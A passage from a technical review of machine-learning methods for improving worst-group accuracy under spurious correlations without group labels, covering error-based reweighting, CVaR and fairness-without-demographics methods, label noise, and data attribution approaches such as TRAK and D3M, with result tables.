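Garg and colleagues assume only that the model agrees with the shortcut on a share 1 − ε of all examples, but the proof needs a stronger assumption. On Waterbirds, a perfect bird classifier agrees with the background 95% of the time, so it satisfies the stated assumption with ε = 0.05. The formula then gives a minority share of 50%, although a perfect classifier makes no errors. The proof requires the model to follow the shortcut equally often in both groups, and real networks don't, because they also learn something about birds. The network that produced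 Liu and colleagues' error set misclassified about 49% of the minority images and 3% of the majority images. About 46% of its errors came from the two minority groups, which is well below 72% but still nine times their share of the data.

### Neural classification trees

Garg and colleagues use the errors to build groups into the model. Their neural classification tree starts with a network trained for one to three passes over the training data. It then splits each class into "easy" examples, which the network classified correctly, and "hard" ones, which it misclassified. With two classes, this gives four pseudo-groups. The network continues training with a separate output for each pseudo-group, and the output with the highest score determines the predicted class. The procedure can then split every pseudo-group again. It decides when to stop using the lowest validation accuracy of any pseudo-group,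 so it needs no group labels.

The hard outputs captured 82% of landbirds on water and 74% of waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, and 73% of blond men in CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy by level of label access for these datasets and two sets of handwritten digits. In Undersampled MNIST, the model must tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the digit 8 is rare. In Colored MNIST, the colour of a digit matches its class in 99.5% of the training images.

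| Group labels used | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Undersampled MNIST | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | Group DRO | 90.7 | 89.3 | 96.8 | 78.5 |
| Validation only | Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 92.2 | 74.5 |
| Validation only | Correct-n-Contrast | 88.5 | 88.8 | 92.8 | 77.4 |
| Validation only | Deep feature reweighting | 92.1 | 86.9 | 97.1 | – |
| None | Standard training | 63.3 | 40.3 | 93.9 | 0.0 |
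| None | GEORGE | 76.2 | 53.7 | 95.7 | 76.4 |
| None | ExMap | 92.5 | 84.4 | 96.7 | – |
| None | Neural classification tree | 88.0 | 86.1 | 93.7 | 72.9 |

(Correct-n-Contrast, like Just Train Twice, starts from a first model's errors. GEORGE infers groups by clustering a model's internal representations, and ExMap by clustering heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction.)

On these figures, the tree recovered 90% of group DRO's gain on Waterbirds and 93% on CelebA and Colored MNIST. But Garg and colleagues took most of the results for other methods, including standard training, from earlier papers. The tree beat the standard training that Idrissi and colleagues tuned using validation labels by only 2.5 points on Waterbirds and 6.4 on CelebA.

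On Undersampled MNIST, the tree did slightly worse than standard training. The digit 8 makes up only 0.5% of the training images, but a network learns to recognise it easily, so many 8s end up among the easy examples. The formula predicts this failure when a model doesn't follow the shortcut. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot isolate a minority whose features are easy to learn, and that severe class imbalance may worsen this problem.

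They also offer a theoretical reason for keeping separate outputs. In a simple model with one spurious and one core feature, the best single linear classifier misclassifies 15.9% of its worst group. Two specialists, one for the majority and one for the minority, each misclassify only 1.3% of their own group. This comparison assumes that each example goes to the right specialist. For a photograph of a bird, choosing the right specialist requires knowing whether the background matches the class, and anyone who knew this and could see the background would already know the class. A working system therefore could not achieve the full 14.6-point advantage.

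### Predictions that change when the image is blurred

Error-based methods have to identify minority examples before the network memorises them. Kumar instead tried to detect the memorisation. He argues that a fully trained network classifies most majority examples by a shared rule but fits minority examples individually, so its predictions for minority examples should be more fragile.

The test blurs each training image and checks whether the predicted class changes. On Waterbirds, a blur spanning about a tenth of the image's width changed the prediction for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. The test flagged 462 images, including 169 of the 240 minority examples, for a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%.

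Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained the network from the same starting point, giving the four resulting pseudo-groups equal weight.

| Test accuracy | Standard training | Balanced pseudo-groups | Balanced true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.7 | 97.8 | 96.8 |
| Landbird on water | 77.8 | 81.0 | 89.7 |
| Waterbird on land | 57.3 | 80.8 | 85.8 |
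| Waterbird on water | 93.6 | 93.5 | 91.9 |

The 82% recovery reported earlier is for the worst group, waterbirds on land. Accuracy on the other minority group, landbirds on water, rose by only 3.2 points, compared with 11.9 with the true labels, a recovery of 27%.

False alarms probably explain part of the difference. About half of the flagged waterbirds (39 of 76) were true minority examples, but only about a third of the flagged landbirds (130 of 386) were, because even a low false-alarm rate produces many errors among 3,498 landbirds on land. After balancing, landbirds on water carried about 9% of the total weight instead of the 25% they would have carried with true labels. Kumar considers false alarms fairly harmless, since they only give some majority images extra weight. But the images in a pseudo-group share a fixed total weight, so each false alarm reduces the weight left for minority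 images.

The evidence comes from one dataset and one random seed, and Kumar tried only one size of blur. Blurring may also suit Waterbirds especially well, because it removes fine detail from the bird but leaves the colours of the sea or forest, so a prediction based on the background doesn't change. If a shortcut depended on fine detail, such as a scanner's texture or a small watermark, blurring might flag majority-group examples instead.

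*ProME*, another recent method, tries to identify minority examples during training. It measures how much closer each example is to the average of its own class than to the average of the nearest other class in the network's representation. It then treats the half with the smallest differences as likely exceptions to the shortcut. On Waterbirds, minority examples can make up at most 10% of that half, since they are only 5% of the data. With group-labelled validation data used to fit the last layer and choose the model, *ProME* averaged 87.0% worst-group accuracy across its benchmarks, compared with 83.9% for the best alternative using the same labels.

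### Training for the worst-off fraction

Fairness researchers reached a similar idea by asking whether a developer could protect every group above a certain size without identifying the groups. One way is to choose a fraction α and minimise the average loss over that fraction of the training examples with the highest losses. This average is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It is never lower than the average loss of any group that makes up at least α of the data. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) states this result for a wider family of methods.

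Take a group with share *p* of the data, where *p* ≥ α, and sort all the examples from highest loss to lowest.

1. The top *p* of the list has as many examples as the group. No set of that size can have a higher average loss than the top of the list, so the group's average loss is at most the average over the top *p*.
2. Now shrink the top *p* to the top α. This removes the examples with the lowest losses in the set, so the average stays the same or rises.
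3. The average over the worst α is therefore at least as high as the group's average loss.

The argument depends only on the group's size. If a model's average loss on its worst 10% of examples is low, its average loss is also low for every ethnic group, age band or dialect that makes up at least 10% of the data, including groups nobody thought to record.

But the bound can be far too high. Suppose that group B has 100 members, each with a loss of 0.5, and group A has 900, of whom 100 have a loss of 2 and the rest 0.1. The average loss is 0.5 for group B and 0.31 for group A, so B is worse off. However, the 10% of examples with the highest loss all come from group A, so minimising the loss on them would direct all the effort at the better-served group. The bound is useless if the loss counts errors, because a model that is wrong on 15% of examples is wrong on all of its worst 10%, which puts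 the bound at 100%.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, developed a related method for services that retrain on their own users' data. If a speech recogniser works badly for people with a certain accent, some of them stop using it, the next training set contains fewer of them, and the next model may serve them even worse. Their method minimises the worst average loss over all reweightings of the data within a set distance of the original. For a chosen threshold η, this amounts to minimising

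average of [max(loss − η, 0)]²

Examples with losses below η contribute nothing, and each example above it contributes the square of the amount by which its loss exceeds η. With a suitable setting, the worst-case loss again bounds the loss of every group above a minimum size. Hashimoto and colleagues note that the bound is tight when losses vary between groups but little within them, and loose in cases like the example above.

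A simulation tested the method on two groups of equal size. A single dividing line could classify both groups well, but the best line for either group alone was only 50% accurate on the other. Users left in proportion to the errors they experienced. Under standard training, small random differences between the groups grew, and in most runs the lagging group rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds. The worst-case method kept accuracy at about 80%.

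They also built text-autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in what they estimated to be African-American English and Standard American English, varying the mix of the two. They recruited 1,000 people online, and each retyped ten tweets from one of the dialects using one system. They then used the participants' answers to simulate how the user base would change. For African-American English, the worst-case method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the share of users who would stay from 0.70 to 0.85. Satisfaction and retention for the other dialect fell slightly. The study did not observe real users leaving, and participants retyped assigned tweets instead of writing in their own dialect.

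Hashimoto and colleagues advised against using their method for loans, criminal justice or admissions. The worst-off people it finds may not be the demographic groups known to suffer discrimination.

### Why fixed error sets did better

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, CVaR raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.6% to only 75.9%, while Just Train Twice raised it to 86.7%. Averaged over the four datasets, CVaR gained about 6 points and Just Train Twice gained 16.

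Liu and colleagues blame the way CVaR keeps changing which examples it emphasises. At every step it reselects the examples the model does worst on, so as soon as the model improves on one group, the emphasis moves to another. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land that received extra weight dropped as low as 20%, whereas Just Train Twice kept nearly 90% of them in its fixed error set. When the researchers recomputed that error set every 10 passes, worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they updated it every 50 passes.

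The bound is also of limited use here because it covers only groups with a share of at least α. The worst groups in Waterbirds and MultiNLI each make up about 1% of the data, but the best-performing values of α were 0.2 and 0.5, so the guarantee didn't apply to them. On CelebA, the best value was 0.00852, exactly the share of blond men. CVaR also helped most on CelebA, raising worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 64.4%, although average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 82.5%.

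### Adversarially reweighted learning

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, kept the worst-case aim but restricted which examples could gain weight together. They train two models in alternation. The learner performs the task, such as predicting income. The adversary sees each person's recorded features and class label, but no protected attribute, and assigns a score *f* between 0 and 1. With *n* people in the data, the learner then gives each one the weight

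weight = 1 + *n* × (the person's score ÷ the sum of all scores)

The adversary adjusts its scores to raise the learner's weighted loss, and the learner adjusts its predictions to lower it. Because the adversary is a simple linear model, it cannot pick out individuals and can only raise the weight of people who share some recognisable combination of features and class, which the researchers call a computationally identifiable region. If members of a protected group resemble one another in their other features, the adversary may raise their weights together, but it should not be able to do this for examples the learner gets wrong at random.

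The experiments used the Adult dataset to predict income, LSAC to predict law school admission and COMPAS to predict reoffending. The table shows the score of the worst-off race or sex group, measured as the probability, in per cent, that the model ranks a positive case above a negative one.

| Dataset | Standard training | Hashimoto and colleagues' method | Adversarial reweighting | Reweighting by true group and class |
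|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 86.7 | 86.9 | 88.1 | 87.7 |
| LSAC | 79.0 | 68.3 | 79.8 | 78.4 |
| COMPAS | 67.4 | 61.6 | 65.8 | 67.8 |

On Adult and LSAC, adversarial reweighting did slightly better than both standard training and reweighting with true group labels, but on COMPAS it did worse than either. Reweighting with true labels was a weak oracle here, since it fell below standard training on LSAC, and Lahoti and colleagues did not compare their method with group DRO. Still, they chose their settings by overall performance and used no group labels for training or tuning, which makes this a stricter test of label-free training than the one Just Train Twice passed.

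Class balance also contributed to this result. Only 23% of people in the Adult data belong to the high-income class, and the adversary gave all of them high weights, even those the learner classified correctly. But class balance cannot explain the whole result, because the oracle in the table also balanced the classes within each group.

Adversarial reweighting depends on a link between the protected attribute and the recorded data. A linear model could predict race with 90% accuracy on Adult and 94% on LSAC, but only 61% on COMPAS, where the method failed. These accuracies are hard to interpret without group sizes, because always guessing the largest group can also be highly accurate. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee anything for a group if the data contain no information about who belongs to it.

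*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (Cai, Khalili and Zhang, 2025) describes a later approach that creates its own groups instead of trying to match demographic ones. It trains one model to divide people into groups and a separate classifier for each group. The aim is for people in each group to be better served on average by their own classifier than by a common one or any other group's. This does not require protected attributes, and the researchers argue that a learned division can capture differences between people that race or gender miss. But the aim applies only to the groups the algorithm creates, so a protected group spread across several of them could still fare badly.

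### Mislabelled and hard examples

All these methods may emphasise mislabelled or unclear examples instead of the minority, because a photograph of a landbird labelled "waterbird", or one too dark to make out, also produces a high loss. Methods that choose small training subsets by difficulty have the same problem.

The enrichment formula shows how serious it can be. Suppose that a model follows the background perfectly, but a share η of the labels, chosen at random, are wrong. A majority example with a wrong label now looks like an exception to the shortcut and joins the error set. A minority example with a wrong label looks like a normal case and drops out. The share of genuine, correctly labelled minority examples among the errors is then

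(1 − η)(1 − ρ) ÷ [ηρ + (1 − η)(1 − ρ)]

The same formula applies with η in place of ε. On data like Waterbirds, the minority's share of the errors falls from 100% to 72% when 2% of the labels are wrong, to 32% when 10% are wrong, and to 17% when 20% are wrong.

Zhai and colleagues demonstrated the effect on COMPAS. With the original training data, CVaR and Hashimoto and colleagues' method were less accurate than standard training, both on average and for the worst group, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. Zhai and colleagues then removed the 1,000 of 5,049 training examples that were hardest for a standard model, in five rounds of 200, and both methods became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, both methods deteriorated sharply again, while standard training hardly changed. On Adult, the performance of Lahoti and colleagues' adversary also declined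 with label noise, but Hashimoto and colleagues' method fell much further once the share of wrong labels exceeded the 20% set as its minimum group size.

Standard remedies for label noise tend to make matters worse because they work in the opposite direction. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) points out that they trust examples with low losses, while methods for group robustness seek out those with high losses. Using a first model that resists label noise doesn't solve the problem either. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) explains that such a model correctly disagrees with the wrong labels, so the mislabelled examples still count as errors. Most of them come from the majority because it is larger. In the paper's experiments, the error set included the true minority examples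 at every noise level, but mislabelled majority examples increasingly outnumbered them as the noise rose.

Zhai and colleagues' remedy is to discard the small fraction of examples with the highest losses and train on the highest-loss examples among the rest. This made worst-case training more accurate and more stable on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) applies a similar combination to models that predict the time until an event. But the developer has to guess how much to discard, and a small minority may be among the first examples discarded. On Waterbirds, discarding 2% would remove 96 images, more than the 56 that show waterbirds on land.

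*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) defends high-loss selection by arguing that mislabelled examples have erratic losses during training, whereas minority examples have steadily high ones, so a method that repeatedly selects high-loss examples should mostly pick the minority. When 10% and 20% of labels were flipped in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, giving extra weight to high-loss examples worked better than giving it to random ones. This supports selection by loss under moderate noise, but it is only indirect evidence about minorities, because the experiment tested how well models handle unfamiliar kinds of images and did not measure accuracy by group.

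Examples that are correctly labelled but hard seem to be less of a threat. Liu and colleagues replaced every image in their Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group, which removed the emphasis on hard images but kept the mix of groups. Worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, so the benefit came almost entirely from the mix of groups rather than the difficulty of individual images.

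Wrong labels are most damaging when they are concentrated in the minority, as when doctors underdiagnose a disease in one group of patients. Developers can deal with random errors by correcting each doubtful label using the labels of similar examples, then retraining. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reports that this works much less well when the errors are concentrated in minority groups, even if the overall error rate is moderate. Its alternative gives more weight to training examples that resemble a reference set of minority examples, and does not use losses. Building the reference set requires validation data with correct class labels and known groups.

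## The case against needing them: tracing errors back to training examples

Error-based methods give extra weight to training examples that the model gets wrong. Data attribution instead estimates how much each training example raises or lowers the model's performance on a particular test example. Suppose a model misclassifies a duck photographed in a forest. If training without a photograph of a sparrow among trees would make the model more likely to recognise the duck, that photograph contributed to the error, even if the model classifies the sparrow correctly. A developer can add up these effects over all the test examples in a group and remove the training examples that harm the group most. This requires no group labels in the training set, but the developer still has to decide which test examples form the group.

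### Linear datamodels

The obvious way to measure an example's effect is to train once with it and once without it, but this takes an extra training run for every example. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, instead learned to predict the outcome of training from the list of examples used. For a test example *z* and a training subset *D*, their linear datamodel is, apart from a constant:

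predicted margin on *z* = sum of τ(*z*)<sub>i</sub> over the training examples *i* in *D*

The margin measures how confidently the model gets *z* right. With two classes it is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct class, so it is zero at 50% and negative when the model is wrong. The coefficient τ(*z*)<sub>i</sub> is how much including training example *i* changes that margin. A linear datamodel adds these effects together, so it cannot represent a case where two photographs are nearly identical and the network needs only one of them.

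To estimate the coefficients, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. They recorded each network's margin on each test image and fitted the coefficients by linear regression, with a penalty that sets most of them to zero. The regression's predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins of networks trained on new random subsets. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images selected using the coefficients, or 0.4% of the data, was enough to make the network misclassify the image.

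Each network took 17 seconds to train, but training 300,000 of them takes 59 days on a single graphics processor. This approach is infeasible for larger models.

### How TRAK estimates the coefficients

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, estimate the coefficients from far fewer models, by treating a trained network as if it were a logistic regression:

1. Train a network and calculate the gradient of the margin for every example. The gradient lists how much the margin would change if each of the network's parameters rose slightly.
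2. Shorten each gradient, which may have millions of entries, by multiplying it by a random matrix. This roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are.
3. Apply a standard formula for the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression, with the shortened gradients as the inputs.
4. Repeat with networks trained on different random subsets, and average the results.
5. Shrink the scores towards zero and set the smallest to exactly zero, since most training examples have no real effect on a given prediction.

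Writing *g*(*z*) for the shortened gradient of the test example, *g*<sub>i</sub> for that of training example *i*, and *p*<sub>i</sub> for the probability the network gives to that training example's recorded class, the formula in step 3 is

τ(*z*)<sub>i</sub> = *g*(*z*)ᵀ (Σ<sub>j</sub> *g*<sub>j</sub> *g*<sub>j</sub>ᵀ)<sup>−1</sup> *g*<sub>i</sub> × (1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)

The score is positive when changing the network to fit example *i* better would also raise its margin on *z*, and negative when it would lower that margin. The inverse matrix in the middle discounts whatever many training examples have in common, because removing one of many similar examples changes little. The last factor comes from the loss, whose slope with respect to the margin has size 1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>. An example that the network already fits with near certainty therefore has almost no effect. (The formula printed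 in the D3M paper, discussed next, has the test example's probability in this factor, which would give every training example the same discount.)

Park and colleagues tested the scores by training five times on each of 100 random halves of the data and checking whether the scores ranked the resulting margins correctly. TRAK did about as well as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation.

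### D3M: removing the examples that harm the worst groups

Data Debiasing with Datamodels, or D3M, uses these scores to choose training data. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, the conference version of their 2024 paper, start from a validation set with known groups. They average the TRAK scores over the validation examples in each group, which gives τ(*g*)<sub>i</sub>, the effect of training example *i* on group *g*. They then combine the groups into one alignment score, giving more weight to groups with a higher average loss ℓ<sub>g</sub>:

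*A*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>g</sub> exp(ℓ<sub>g</sub>) τ(*g*)<sub>i</sub> ÷ Σ<sub>g</sub> exp(ℓ<sub>g</sub>)

Finally, they remove every training example with a negative score and train a new model on the rest.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are two validation groups, landbirds on land with an average loss of 0.2 and waterbirds on land with an average loss of 1.3. Since exp(0.2) = 1.22 and exp(1.3) = 3.67, the groups get weights of 0.25 and 0.75.

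| Training image | Effect on landbirds on land | Effect on waterbirds on land | Alignment score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Landbird on land, bird barely visible | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.175 | Remove |
| 2. Landbird on land, clear close-up | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.025 | Keep |
| 3. Waterbird on land | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.250 | Keep |
| 4. Waterbird on water, mislabelled "landbird" | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.225 | Remove |

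Removing images 1 and 4 should raise the average margin on waterbirds on land by 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and lower it on landbirds on land by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If the model gave a waterbird a 40% chance of being a waterbird, a margin increase of 0.6 would raise that chance to 55% and change the prediction. Group subsampling would have discarded image 1 or image 2 at random, because both belong to the same group.

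The weighting affects which images are removed. With equal weights, image 1 would score +0.05 and stay. If only the worst group counted, image 2 would be removed too. Because a model may do badly on several groups at once, Jain and colleagues chose a weighting between these two, and they did not tune it.

D3M also treats mislabelled examples differently from the error-based methods, which tend to emphasise them. In CelebA-Age, a version of CelebA in which the model must tell old faces from young, D3M gave the most negative scores to images such as "young" people with grey hair and "old" people with stubble. Many of these had the wrong label, for example because someone had recorded platinum blond hair as grey. Deleting the five worst combinations of age and appearance raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%.

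### AUTO-D3M: replacing the validation labels

D3M needs group labels in the validation set. AUTO-D3M replaces them with pseudo-groups, on the assumption that a model's predictions for a neglected group depend on different training examples from its predictions for everyone else. For each class, the method has four steps:

1. Put the TRAK scores in a table, with one row for each validation example and one column for each training example.
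2. Find the table's top principal component, the direction in which the rows differ from one another most.
3. Give each validation example a score for its position along that direction, and split the class in two at a cut-off.
4. Run D3M with the two halves of each class as its groups.

If a model relies on backgrounds, its predictions for waterbirds over water should depend mainly on other pictures of water, and its predictions for waterbirds on land should depend mainly on pictures of land. The rows for the two groups would then differ systematically, so the top component could separate them even though nobody had recorded the background.

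### The 2024 results

The table shows worst-group accuracy in Jain and colleagues' experiments. In CelebA-Age, most of the old people are men and most of the young people are women, so gender is the spurious feature. CelebA-Blond is the hair-colour task described earlier. The image classifiers were ResNet-18s, which are smaller than the networks in most of the studies above.

| Group labels used | Method | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
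|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard training | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| None | AUTO-D3M | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Validation only | Just Train Twice | 61.0 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| Validation only | Deep feature reweighting | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
| Validation only | D3M | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Training and validation | Group reweighting | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
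| Training and validation | Group subsampling | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| Training and validation | Group DRO | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

Measured against the best method with full labels on each dataset, AUTO-D3M recovered 102% of the oracle gain on CelebA-Age, 85% on CelebA-Blond, 84% on Waterbirds and 74% on MultiNLI. D3M recovered 100%, 99%, 106% and 84% on the same datasets, in that order. (The paper's appendix gives D3M 75.5% on MultiNLI instead of 76.0%, which would lower its recovery there from 84% to 79%.) On Waterbirds, the average of the four group accuracies also rose, from 83.4% with standard training to 90.4% with AUTO-D3M and 91.5% with D3M.

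D3M also discarded less data than balancing. CelebA-Age has about 40,000 majority and 10,000 minority images, so balancing them means removing about 30,000. Jain and colleagues removed only about 10,000, chosen by alignment score. This may explain why D3M beat group subsampling by seven points on CelebA-Age, since the networks were trained from scratch on only the images that remained.

Some of the comparisons give the new methods an advantage, however. Other researchers had obtained 85.5% on Waterbirds with standard training and 86.7% with Just Train Twice. Both methods scored far lower in these comparisons, and both earlier figures are higher than AUTO-D3M's 81.0%. The Waterbirds validation set also contains 133 waterbirds on land, while the much larger training set has only 56. Jain and colleagues note that this helps deep feature reweighting, which trains on the validation set. It must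 also help D3M, which uses those 133 labelled images to decide what to remove, whereas group subsampling learns from the 56. D3M's lead over subsampling on Waterbirds is therefore not evidence that group labels are unnecessary.

### How label-free is AUTO-D3M?

AUTO-D3M used no group labels to choose settings or the final model. But on MultiNLI, Jain and colleagues looked through the components and chose one that separated sentences with negation words from those without, instead of taking the top component. That choice required knowing that negation was the problem, so the 75.0% on MultiNLI is not a label-free result. Their choice also suggests that the direction of greatest variation need not correspond to the group on which the model does poorly. In a set of photographs, it might instead reflect lighting or how closely the subject was framed.

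The size of the pseudo-groups is another concern. For every dataset, Jain and colleagues set the cut-off so that the lower-performing pseudo-group contained 35% of the class's validation examples. Only 5% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set are on land. In a validation set with the same mix, at most one-seventh of the images in that pseudo-group would be true minority images. The benchmark's validation set contains many more of them, but a developer who collected validation data the same way as training data would not have this advantage.

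The CelebA-Blond result suggests that this may not matter much. Women appear in 94% of the images labelled blond, so if the validation set has the same mix, a pseudo-group containing 35% of its blond images could be at most about 17% men. AUTO-D3M still recovered 85% of the oracle gain. The average over a pseudo-group can apparently be useful even when most of its members belong to the majority group.

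Jain and colleagues also tried the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with no group labels. For instance, the top components separated photographs of tench (a fish) held by anglers from those of tench on their own. The researchers then assigned the images to groups by hand, which let them compare AUTO-D3M with a version of D3M that used these labels for validation.

| Class | What divides the groups | Standard training | AUTO-D3M | D3M with hand-labelled groups | Share of D3M's gain recovered |
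|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf | Red coat or not | 22.6 | 39.3 | 52.4 | 56% |
| Tench | Person present or not | 78.1 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 21% |
| Cauliflower | Cooked or not | 63.6 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 99% |
| Strawberry | On a plate or not | 35.6 | 50.5 | 51.9 | 91% |

Accuracy over all 1,000 classes fell by less than 0.3 points in every case. The test is closer to a developer's real situation than the benchmarks are, because nobody had planted the correlations. But the researchers defined the groups after seeing what the components had separated, so the test could not reveal groups that the method had missed. Each class had only 50 test images, so one image in a group of 20 would change that group's accuracy by five points.

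### The cost and accuracy of attribution

Jain and colleagues averaged TRAK scores over 100 models, each trained on half of the data. This takes roughly as much computation as 50 full training runs, plus computing the gradients, before the final model is trained. Just Train Twice needs two runs. Park and colleagues point out that several saved checkpoints from one training run can replace separate models, but D3M's published results used the full ensemble. D3M requires this computation in addition to labelling the validation set, and AUTO-D3M avoids only the labelling.

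The ensemble is so large because scores from a single model are noisy. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, describe how averaging helps. If *c* is the ratio of noise to signal in one model's scores, measured as variances, then with *E* models

correlation with true effects = noise-free correlation ÷ √(1 + *c*/*E*)

If *c* were 9, a single model would reach 32% of the noise-free correlation and 100 models would reach 96%. The true effects are also hard to measure. Vary and colleagues found that, for a typical test image, retraining a network on the same half of CIFAR-10 with a new random seed caused 3.4 times as much variance in the outputs as changing which half the network saw.

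Attribution also becomes less accurate as more examples are removed. *MAGIC* (2025) presents a more exact method that predicted the effect of dropping a random 1% of the training data almost perfectly, but did worse at 20% because the effects of individual examples no longer add up. Other methods in its comparison often had correlations below 0.4 with the true outcomes. D3M removed about 20% of CelebA-Age and chose those images for their extreme scores rather than at random, so its scores are unlikely to predict exactly how much a group will gain. But the scores only have to separate harmful examples from useful ones, and the researchers measured the accuracies reported above on retrained models.

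It is less clear whether the approach would work for large language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the real effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's training data. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) looked for single training examples that could explain biased answers and found none for the large majority of biased prompts. The bias in those answers probably comes from many examples. D3M can add up many small effects, but if the harm is spread thinly, removing it would require discarding much more data.

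### Influence-based successors

Most later work in this line uses influence functions, which estimate how a small change in one example's weight would change the trained model. TRAK's formula is closely related to them. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* avoids the ensemble by applying them only to a network's last layer, where the calculation is exact. It trains the network in the standard way on about 90% of the training data. It then repeatedly retrains the last layer on the remaining 10%, each time giving more weight to the examples that would most reduce the loss on the worst-performing validation groups.

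The method's worst-group accuracy averaged 82.5% over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, compared with 82.0% for group DRO with full labels. Flipping 40% of the class labels in the reweighted data did little harm, because mislabelled minority examples ended up with weights near zero. But the method needs enough group-labelled validation data to split in two. One half guides the weights and the other selects the final model, since using the same examples for both leads to overfitting.

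Other recent methods need even more labels. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calculates each training example's influence on two demographic groups and reduces the weight of examples that favour the advantaged one. Its more flexible version at least halved the gap between groups in 19 of 28 combinations of dataset and fairness measure, but it needs the protected attribute of every training example. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) requires the same information and a small reference dataset with unbiased class labels.

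*A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses no group labels. It measures self-influence, which is how much removing a training example would change the model's loss on that example. This is a standard way to find mislabelled data, since a model can rarely predict a wrong label from the remaining examples. It worked poorly for finding minority examples, with precision mostly below 25%, because the model can learn from other gulls to recognise one in a desert.

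Jung and colleagues therefore calculated self-influence after only five passes through the data, using a loss function that makes the model rely more on the shortcut. They took the 100 highest-scoring images in each class, did this with three networks, and kept the images that appeared in all three sets. Fine-tuning a standard model with extra emphasis on these images raised its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.7% to 87.6%. They used the same number of images and passes for every dataset, and took the model from the final pass rather than using validation data to choose one.

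The gains were smaller on a version of CIFAR-10 in which each class usually comes with its own type of image corruption. When minority examples made up 0.5% to 5% of the data, the method recovered 47% to 70% of group DRO's gain in accuracy on an unbiased test set. When the training data contained no spurious correlation, the method lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 73.6%. A developer without group labels may not know in advance whether there is a correlation to remove.

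## Oracle and label-free subsets compared directly

Most of the methods described so far differ in more than their use of group labels. Just Train Twice trains two networks, D3M needs about a hundred, and group DRO changes what the network minimises. A cleaner test changes only the rule for choosing examples and keeps the subset size, network and training procedure the same. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, at Princeton University and Meta, ran this test on ten datasets in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*.

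The study examined coresets, small subsets of the training data meant to stand in for the whole. Developers use coresets to save computation and usually judge them by average accuracy, which can stay high even when a coreset leaves out a minority group.

### Five scores and an oracle

Most coreset methods first give every example a score and then apply a policy that decides which scores to keep. Three of the five scores in the study come from a network trained on the full dataset. The one that matters most here is EL2N, the distance between the network's predicted probabilities *p* and the correct answer *y*, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for all others:

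EL2N score = √[(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *y*<sub>1</sub>)² + … + (*p*<sub>k</sub> − *y*<sub>k</sub>)²]

With two classes, this equals √2 times the probability the network gives to the wrong class. A landbird in a forest scores 0.03 if the network gives it a 98% chance of being a landbird. A waterbird in the same forest scores 1.27 if the network gives it a 10% chance of being a waterbird. The uncertainty score measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities over the classes. The forgetting score counts how often the network learns an example and later gets it wrong.

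The two embedding scores, SelfSup and SupProto, use a pretrained network to turn each example into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar examples are close together. SelfSup groups the embeddings into clusters and measures each example's distance from the nearest cluster centre. SupProto measures each example's distance from the centre of its own class. Both give high scores to unusual examples, whether or not a network misclassifies them.

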